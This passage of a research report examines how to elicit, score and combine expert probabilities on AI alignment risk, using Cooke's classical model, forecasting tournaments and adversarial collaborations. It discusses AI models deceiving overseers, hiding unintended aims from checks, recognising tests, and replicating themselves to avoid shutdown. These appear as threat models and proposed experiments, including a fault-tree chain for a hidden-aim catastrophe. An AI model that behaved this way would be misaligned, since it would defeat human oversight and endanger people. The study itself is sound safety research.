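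The answers would also imply a forecast of whether the experiment will succeed. Suppose an expert gives interpretability a 30% chance of finding the aim, and would raise this to 60% if the experiment succeeded and lower it to 20% if it failed. Today's figure should be the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. To get 30%, the expert must think the experiment has a 25% chance of success. The organisers could show the expert this number and ask whether it is right. Within a year they would know the result and could begin to compare the panel's forecasts with what happened.

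## Can expert probabilities about AI be tested and combined?

The organisers of a Delphi panel cannot tell its good forecasters from its bad ones until they see which forecasts come true. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s that tests experts before anyone relies on them. The experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and those who do well get more weight. In alignment, the method could work for forecasts about experiments in the next year or two, if someone pays for the experiments. It helps much less with estimates of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

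### How Cooke's model scores an expert

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the usual procedure for Cooke's "classical model". An expert answers each question with three numbers, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an expert asked how many of 500 test prompts a model will recognise as tests might answer 300, 400 and 470.

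The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. No one will match those shares exactly on a short list of questions, so the organisers need to measure how large the mismatch is.

The organisers use relative entropy to measure how far the observed shares are from the expected shares. For each interval, they multiply the observed share by the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected share, then add the four results. They multiply this sum by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). The calibration score is the probability of getting a result at least that large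 under this distribution, which is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly through bad luck.

Here is the calculation for two experts who each answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Expert A: questions | Expert A: term | Expert B: questions | Expert B: term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
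| Between the 5% and 50% values | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 0.45 | 5 | 0.053 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Relative entropy (sum of terms) | | | 0.075 | | 0.751 |
| Multiplied by 2N = 20 | | | 1.50 | | 15.01 |
| **Calibration score** | | | **0.68** | | **0.002** |

Expert A's 90% ranges missed one of ten true values, as 90% ranges should. Expert B's missed six, so B is badly overconfident. Expert A's calibration score of 0.68 is better than it looks, because the highest possible score with ten questions is about 0.83. A perfect score would require a fractional number of true values in each interval.

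An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also score how informative the answers are. They compare each expert's distribution with a flat one over the range that covers everyone's answers and the true value, plus a 10% margin on each side. If that range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of about 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15.

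An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score. Calibration nearly always has the larger effect because, according to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if Expert B's answers were three times as informative as Expert A's, A would get more than 100 times B's weight.

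Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The theory behind the model requires a cut-off, because without one an expert might increase their weight by misstating their beliefs, but it doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. The organisers usually find it by trial. They combine all the experts' answers into a weighted average, score that average on the seed questions as if it were another expert, drop the worst-calibrated person and repeat. They keep the combination that scores best.

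### Whether the weights help

Experts need this testing more than their reputations suggest. Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which 322 experts answered between 7 and 17 seed questions each. Only 87 experts scored above 0.05 for calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Asking experts to rate one another is a poor substitute for seed questions. In a review of six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, peer rankings correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. An alignment panel that gave more weight to its most respected members could easily make the same mistake of treating reputation as a sign of performance.

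Showing that the weights improve answers to the questions people care about is harder, since organisers seldom learn the true answers. Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the same 33 studies, using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights. The performance-weighted average beat an equally weighted one on the combined score in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

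The weighted averages scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, their calibration was worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight score, but they were about twice as informative, and the overall score multiplies the two. A regulator who mostly needs the stated range to contain the truth might reasonably prefer equal weights.

*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) questioned how well the method performs on new questions and whether it rewards experts for answering each one honestly. Clemen removed one seed question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights won in only nine studies, and chance alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five.

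Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, confirmed the half of Clemen's numbers he checked, but objected to the test because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict that same question. Cooke instead took 13 studies with many seed questions, split each study's questions into halves, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

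The objection is convincing for short lists of questions, where removing one can change a score two- or threefold. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the largest favourable review, and other teams' results are mixed. Lin and Cheng, who extended Clemen's test to more studies, found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis and none in the next. A much larger test by Eggstaff and colleagues found a clear advantage for them.

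The choice of score also matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that many comparisons judge the weights by the same formula that produced them, which may favour Cooke's method. Cooke's reply to Clemen gives an example of how much the score can matter. Two forecasters each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A common quadratic score favours the second forecaster, by 0.835 to 0.665, and Cooke treats this as a defect of that score. But anyone who noticed the pattern would much rather have the second forecaster, whose forecasts are badly calibrated but identify exactly which days will be wet.

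### Letting the experts talk

Cooke's model combines answers by formula, so the experts never have to discuss them. Two other well-known protocols include discussion, for different purposes. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts discuss the question before giving the final estimates that are combined. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), a facilitator leads the group towards a single distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the whole discussion.

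| | Cooke's model | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Once | Before and after discussion | Before discussion |
| Purpose of discussion | Not needed | To clear up wording and share evidence | To agree on one distribution |
| What produces the final answer | A formula with weights from seed questions | A formula | The group, with a facilitator |
| Main danger | Poor seed questions | Experts may drift towards one another | Forceful members may sway the group |

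SHELF suits a group whose members mainly hold different pieces of the same evidence. It looks like a poor choice for alignment, where the two sides of the role-playing dispute would have to agree on one distribution that perhaps neither believes. Averaging their answers, as in IDEA, can also hide this split, but the organisers still have each person's final answer and can publish the spread.

An alignment panel would benefit from combining IDEA's discussion with Cooke's seed questions. The discussion would catch misread questions, a persistent problem in this field, and the seed questions would show which experts give ranges that are too narrow. The drawback is the time required. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that more seed questions give a better estimate of each expert's calibration but take longer to answer.

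### The ice-sheet elicitation

The best model for an alignment panel is probably a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Researchers can't observe in advance how Greenland and Antarctica will respond to 5°C of warming, but they measure the ice every year, and those measurements can supply seed questions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, concluded that planners should allow for more than two metres of total sea-level rise this century.

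The organisers held one workshop in Washington and another near London, with 22 experts in all. They asked how much snow each ice sheet would gain and how much meltwater and ice it would lose. One expert in each workshop misunderstood a definition or a baseline, so the organisers excluded their answers. The other 20 answered 16 seed questions. Bamber and colleagues report in their supplement that calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001, although all the participants were active researchers in the subject. Eight experts scored above 0.01, and two of them received 58% of the weight.

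Cooke's usual procedure would have kept only those two. The organisers instead chose a cut-off of 0.01 to include more people, which reduced the combined score only from 0.49 to 0.48. But the cut-off had a large effect on the extremes. For 5°C of warming by 2200, the best-scoring cut-off for the Washington group gives a median ice-sheet contribution of 1.18 metres and a 5% chance of more than 5.05 metres. The lower cut-off gives almost the same median, 1.12 metres, but raises the 5% level to 7.69 metres. An alignment panel should report its results under several cut-offs, because its readers will care most about the extremes.

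The experts also judged how strongly the ice sheets' contributions to sea-level rise would be correlated. In the warmer scenario for 2300, the combined contribution has a 5% chance of exceeding 9.66 metres. Assuming independence would have lowered that figure to 8.23 metres. Dependence also matters when experts estimate the steps of a threat model separately. Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%, but if the same deceptive behaviour defeats both, it could be close to 10%. A panel therefore needs to ask for the probability that the second safeguard fails given that the first has failed.

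Bamber and colleagues list the participants by name but identify each set of scores only by a number. They also recalculated the scores leaving out each expert in turn, and found that removing any one expert made little difference. An assessment of alignment research could easily do both.

### What happened when forecasters predicted AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the best-known attempt to compare different kinds of experts on AI risk, didn't use Cooke's model. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. In announcing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute described two groups: specialists in subjects such as AI, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

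The groups remained far apart. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. (In a later project with participants chosen for their disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute recorded estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) The tournament raised the question of whether people who forecast the near future well tend to take the same side on the distant future.

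By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
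| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This is only weak evidence that the specialists are more believable about extinction, because the four results have a common cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, and so are closer to one observation than to four. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

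Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting people by their record would probably not have moved the tournament's risk estimates consistently in either direction. Near-term skill could still be relevant to long-term judgement. The groups' skills differed very little, and many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters, so the questions were poorly suited to identifying exceptional forecasters.

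Combining the forecasts helped. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual answers, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. An alignment panel should score both rules alongside its members. If a member can't beat a trend line when forecasting how well models recognise tests, there is little reason to prefer that member's forecast to the trend.

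The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward.

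The panel's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, included a forecast of progress on a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Questions like this could give the panel dozens of scored forecasts per person within a few years, more than almost any of Cooke's studies had. An alignment assessment could add its own questions to the panel, which would cost less than starting another one. The sample would need more people who work on alignment, though, because an economist's record on company valuations is weak evidence of how well they can judge questions about interpretability.

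### From benchmark scores to the chance of harm

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot study that used the IDEA protocol to turn test results into estimates of harm. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in creating malware.

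The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models then available, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

This exercise put a number on one step of a threat model and tied it to something anyone can measure, but the estimates are weak. Of the 20 experts invited, only seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misread the question. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, including five minutes of discussion. The workshop had no seed questions, so nobody knows whether an expert who said 60% was better calibrated than one who said 30%. The 25% starting figure may also have kept some estimates low, since people often adjust too little from a number they have just seen.

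Experts are scarce, so researchers have tried using AI models as substitutes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the two for a model of ransomware attacks. On questions about probabilities, the AI models' answers were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts differed less among themselves than the human experts did, and their estimates didn't always rise when a hypothetical AI system could do harder tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists this steady increase among the checks a simulated expert should pass before wide use.

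An AI system's estimates can match those of human experts and still be wrong, especially when the experts disagree. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn of circularity, since the systems making the estimates have the same architecture as the systems being assessed. This is a nuisance in cybersecurity but close to disqualifying in alignment, where the question may be whether models like the one giving the estimate would mislead people.

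Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see no way to test a whole model of catastrophic risk against events that haven't happened, but they suggest testing parts of it. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI model's help. If experts had predicted that the AI model would double the novices' success rate, the result would show how far off they were, just as the answer to a seed question would.

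### Three seed questions for alignment

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and closely resembles the questions the panel wants answered. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores don't predict performance in the experts' own field. They describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes whose seed questions were about fish catches and water costs in a year whose figures hadn't yet come out. The main questions were about the same quantities in 2025 and in an imagined world without the invasive species.

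Alignment has few official statistics, so a panel would often have to commission the experiments that provide the answers. These three questions could be resolved by the end of November 2027:

1. "In September 2027, an outside evaluator shows the newest public model from each of three named companies 500 prompts from unpublished tests and 500 from real use. What percentage of the 1,000 prompts will the most accurate model label correctly?"
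2. "One team trains 40 versions of an open model, each with a different hidden aim. Another team receives the models but not the training data, and has a month to find the aims with interpretability tools. How many of the 40 will it describe correctly?"
3. "A team trains a model to deceive users in certain situations, then trains it to be honest until it deceives them in fewer than 1% of those situations. Other researchers write 1,000 prompts for situations that the model hasn't met. In what percentage will it deceive?"

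The answer to each question is a quantity rather than a yes or no, because Cooke's standard format requires experts to give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The interpretability question therefore covers 40 models. With only one model, neither outcome could show that a forecast of 30% was wrong.

The question about hidden aims is the most useful of the three because it closely matches what a funder wants to know about interpretability. It also has the most obvious flaw, which is that researchers would have planted the aims deliberately, and an aim that emerged during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find. The panel could ask the experts separately how far they expect the result to apply to aims that emerge that way.

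AI companies could provide seed questions more cheaply and quickly. Colson and Cooke list unpublished data as a possible source of such questions, and the companies have plenty of unpublished test results. If a company gave its results to the organisers before the elicitation, the organisers could score everyone the same day. The organisers would have to choose which results to use, and the company's own staff would have to skip the questions based on them.

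Three questions are too few to test an expert's calibration. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has about a 65% chance of missing no more than one of three independent questions, and could therefore appear well calibrated. With ten questions, the chance of missing no more than two is about 17%. Ten is also the most common number of questions in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed.

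Ten questions would still provide less information than ten independent ones, because forecasts about AI tend to fail together. Calleo shows that this can badly distort the scores. Suppose progress in 2027 surprises nearly everyone, and 0, 1, 5 and 4 of the true values fall in a careful expert's four intervals, in order. That expert gets a calibration score of about 0.002, the same as Expert B, for what may have been a single mistake. If the ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, a simple correction raises the score to about 0.06.

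In Calleo's simulations, the standard method rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figure depends on how one models the connections between questions. The panel needs questions whose answers have unrelated causes, such as how often independent teams will reproduce published results, or how closely human raters will agree when they judge whether a model's answer is deceptive. Mixing questions whose answers rise with faster progress and questions whose answers fall with it wouldn't help, since a surprise would then put true values at both extremes.

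### Whether skill on seed questions carries over

Someone who is good at predicting next year's experiments may be bad at predicting an event without precedent. The evidence for Cooke's model doesn't address this objection, because the out-of-sample tests use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. In the tournament, near-term accuracy didn't correlate with long-term views, which weakly supports the objection.

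How much the objection matters depends on what the panel wants to know. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject for expert judgement, because it could be measured in theory but not in practice, and related measurements exist. The behaviour of a god is an unsuitable subject, because there are no measurements to learn from. The chance that a given tool will find a hidden aim in a model built in 2028 is much like toxicity, because researchers can test similar tools on similar models. If an expert is overconfident in predicting the results of those tests, that is a good reason to give their answer less weight.

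The chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 is much further from anything researchers can measure. It also depends on what governments, companies and AI developers decide to do, and Colson and Cooke cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour. Applying weights from ten experiments to that question would make the result look more precise than it is. It might also let two or three people determine the answer, as Cooke's usual cut-off would have done for the ice sheets.

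Readers can still learn something about long-range estimates from seed scores, but a bad score is more informative than a good one. If an expert's 90% ranges miss six answers in ten on questions from several unrelated areas, there is little reason to trust that expert's 99% confidence that disaster will, or won't, come by 2100. A good score shows only that the expert is careful about uncertainty on familiar subjects. A panel could therefore use Cooke's weights for forecasts of experiments. For longer-range questions, it could publish every expert's estimate without weights, next to that expert's seed score.

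## Why do alignment researchers disagree, and can a process find out?

Publishing every expert's estimate shows how much experts disagree, but a funder also needs to know why. Two researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 40% may mean different things by "catastrophe", expect different effects from the same training method, or expect powerful AI at different dates. A process can often identify which of these explains the gap, but is much less likely to narrow it.

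### Five sources of disagreement

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) sorts the premises of an argument into definitions, facts, causes, forecasts and values. A disagreement can start from any of these, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source | Example from alignment | What could reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is a coding agent that deletes a database by mistake "misaligned"? | Separate terms for the different things people mean |
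| Fact | How often does a particular model recognise a test? | Measurement, repeated by another team |
| Cause | Does training a model against deception remove the deception or teach the model to hide it? | Controlled experiments |
| Forecast | Will AI systems become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception? | Scored forecasts of earlier milestones, and time |
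| Value | How long should people wait for AI's medical benefits if the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point? | Negotiation, or a decision by someone accountable |

Many disputes have several sources. The argument over whether deceptive models are only playing a role looks factual, but the two sides also use "aim" differently and disagree about what training does, so more deception experiments may not settle it. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier argument that people who picture a problem differently also interpret new information differently. Before anyone ran another experiment, the two sides would need to agree on what "aim" means and what each possible result would show.

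### When "alignment" means competing things

In June 2026, Jha and colleagues argued that people who work on "alignment" are pursuing three goals that can conflict. The first is task reliability, which means that an AI system does what its developers or users want. The second is social judiciousness, which means that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as polarisation. The third is takeover avoidance, which means that it doesn't steer the world towards harmful outcomes. This last goal mostly concerns future systems far more capable than today's.

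A measure that serves one goal can harm another. Reducing a model's hallucinations (false statements it presents as fact) makes the model more reliable, and it spreads less misinformation. Someone worried about AI takeover may object that this also makes the model more competent, and so better able to deceive its overseers unless developers add specific countermeasures. Similarly, training a model to write reasoning that looks unobjectionable improves its visible output but may teach it to hide its intentions.

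Such conflicts may be rare in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, including filtering training data and outside evaluations, serve several goals, but they argue that anyone who believes the goals are broadly compatible has to show it. The same standard applies to them, because they show that conflicts are possible without measuring how common or serious those conflicts are. They list as an open question how much reducing hallucinations increases the capabilities a model would need for scheming.

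They also argue that, since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who prefer the other goals must find a takeover implausible. That doesn't follow, because a researcher might find a takeover quite plausible but think that nobody can do useful work on it yet, or that enough people are already working on it. An assessment therefore shouldn't infer what researchers believe from what they work on.

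The ambiguity matters for regulators too. According to Jha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without separating these goals, even though auditing for demographic bias needs very different methods from auditing for the ability to self-replicate.

### Using language models to find the root of a dispute

Truong and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series with many AI researchers and executives among its guests. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI. Two models then independently broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their work to produce a final version. The models labelled each premise by type and recorded whether the speaker had stated it or left it unstated but required by the argument.

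In the first version of the study, from December 2025, 82 of the resulting arguments were about extinction. Of these, 26 were optimistic and 43 were pessimistic. Pairing every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, and the models judged 1,072 of them to be real disagreements. For each of these, the models looked for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

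Causal premises, forecasts and definitions were the root of disagreement more often than their share of all premises would predict. Truong and colleagues found little disagreement over values and concluded that the dispute about extinction is mainly about whether advanced AI will have properties its designers can't anticipate. If so, that would help an assessment, because experiments and scored forecasts can reduce disagreements about causes and forecasts.

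The models seem to extract arguments reliably. For a September 2026 revision of the study, two people reviewed 200 extracted arguments, found no invented content and had no reservations about 196. But they checked only the extraction stage, and one reviewer's comments mention comparing the arguments with the summaries, which the models had also written.

There is more reason to doubt the later stages. In the revised version, both models found the same conflict over extinction about 74% of the time and traced it to exactly the same premises 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. The models could also agree because they share a bias. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Koçak and others in which language models tended to attribute too many conflicts to causal beliefs. That bias could explain part of the main finding.

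The apparent agreement on values is even less certain. Speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, so the models supplied them. For Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, the models added the premise that humanity's destruction would be bad. He surely believes that, but a model that fills in conventional values for everyone will rarely find a disagreement about values.

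Yampolskiy's disagreement with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers such fears implausible, shows how much the result depends on the procedure. In the first version, the models found a single root, labelled factual: LeCun thinks that good design can control AI, and Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible. "Factual" is an odd label for a claim about systems that don't exist. In the revised version, the models analysed the same two interviews and found three roots:

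- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones (a cause)
- whether the usual pattern, in which people develop countermeasures to new technology, applies when there is no second chance (a fact)

The revised analysis is much more useful, because researchers could investigate each question separately. Still, an assessment shouldn't rely on counts of types that can change this much. The podcast's guests also differ from the people an alignment assessment would study. The pairs set optimists against pessimists, whereas many alignment researchers accept that the risk is serious but disagree about how it arises or which methods would help.

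*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) reports that when language models were asked directly for the cruxes of their own forecasts, their answers were worse than a random shuffle. It proposes having a model reason about the same decision many times and comparing the runs, since a single run typically misses many cruxes. An alignment panel could still use models to draft a list of each expert's premises, as long as the experts corrected their own lists before anyone compared them.

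### Two months of organised argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one they ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of these worried participants. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least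 a million years.

The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Their estimates hardly changed. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk rather than to anything the sceptics said.

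Both groups could summarise each other's best arguments well. This is further evidence against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, at least among people willing to spend 80 hours on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to develop.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 and more careful forecasts on four. They gave the probability of each event and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the estimate would have to be if it didn't. These are some of the results for events by 2030:

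| Event | Worried: chance of event | Worried: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
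| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Someone demonstrates instrumental convergence | 65% | 21% / 21% | 14% | 0.15% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit together exactly.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28% if AI gained that ability by then and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty about catastrophe, on average. Even each participant's best question would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty for the median worried participant and 10% for the median sceptic.

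The question about METR's findings was one of the best for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. Arithmetic partly explains why the change is so small, so it isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their current one.

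For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they trusted would change their minds. An individual can reasonably care about this, but a funder can't pay for a change of mind and would need to know what might cause one. A demonstration of instrumental convergence had no informational value for the median member of either group, so an experiment can interest alignment researchers without being a crux.

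The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

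"Very bad" here included a halving of the population and very low well-being, so the organisers had broadened the outcome as well as extending the period. The longer period probably mattered more, because when they asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations, while the worried group was more willing to trust them. The five-part typology has no separate category for this kind of disagreement. Truong and colleagues had the same problem when they revised their study. They classified disputes about valid grounds for belief as disputes about values, but acknowledged that their scheme doesn't properly separate the two. An assessment could investigate this difference by recording what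 theorists predict before an experiment and counting how often they are right.

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) questioned 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars had usually designed studies together to test their rival predictions, whereas the participants in the AI project only forecast events, most of which they could not check until 2030.

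The version that Rosenberg and colleagues published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 covers two such collaborations, and neither side changed its long-term estimates, according to its abstract on the Wharton School faculty page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*. An assessment should therefore not measure success by convergence. It would do better to judge a collaboration by whether it finds testable cruxes.

People who disagree about a probability can also agree about policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response. For alignment research, the gap between the two groups may matter less than the spread within the worried group, whose final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%. Questions chosen to separate worried people from sceptics may not explain why worried people differ so much from one another.

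### Finding the step where experts part

An argument map shows which claims depend on which others. If experts add probabilities to the claims, the map can be used to calculate an overall probability. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, built such a map of the debate over catastrophic AI risk. Its researchers expanded an earlier diagram of disputed hypotheses by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and put the map into software that could accept probability estimates. A reader can start from a dispute, such as how suddenly AI will improve, and see which threat models depend on it.

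*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) had already applied fault trees, a tool from engineering, to the same problem. To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and works back through the events that could cause it, marking whether all of them have to happen or any one is enough.

The hidden-aim threat model can be a chain of four steps:

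In one scenario, training gives a highly capable model a lasting, unintended aim. The model behaves well in tests, the developers' checks miss the aim, and the model causes a catastrophe after release.

Here are the estimates of three imaginary experts. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Expert X | Expert Y | Expert Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acquires the aim | 60% | 5% | 60% |
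| It behaves well in tests | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The checks miss the aim | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| It causes a catastrophe | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| **Total (product of the four)** | **16.8%** | **1.2%** | **1.2%** |

X's total is 14 times Y's, and almost all of the difference comes from their estimates of how likely training is to produce such aims. Y's total would rise to 14.4% if Y accepted X's figure for that step alone, but only to 1.4% if Y accepted X's figures for all the other steps instead.

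A survey that asked only for totals would group Y and Z together, but different evidence would change their estimates. Suppose a panel ran the seed-question experiment with 40 planted aims, and interpretability tools found almost none of them. If Z then raised their estimate of the chance that the checks miss the aim from 10% to 70%, Z's total would increase sevenfold, to 8.4%. The same result would hardly change Y's total, which would reach only 2% even if the checks were certain to fail. Changing Y's mind would take evidence about whether ordinary training produces lasting aims.

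The total for a chain covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI may be higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies a series of conditional probabilities and warns that this method can miss parallel routes to the same outcome. If Y also estimated an independent 10% chance of catastrophe by another route, such as people relying on persuasive but wrong answers, Y's overall estimate would be about 11%.

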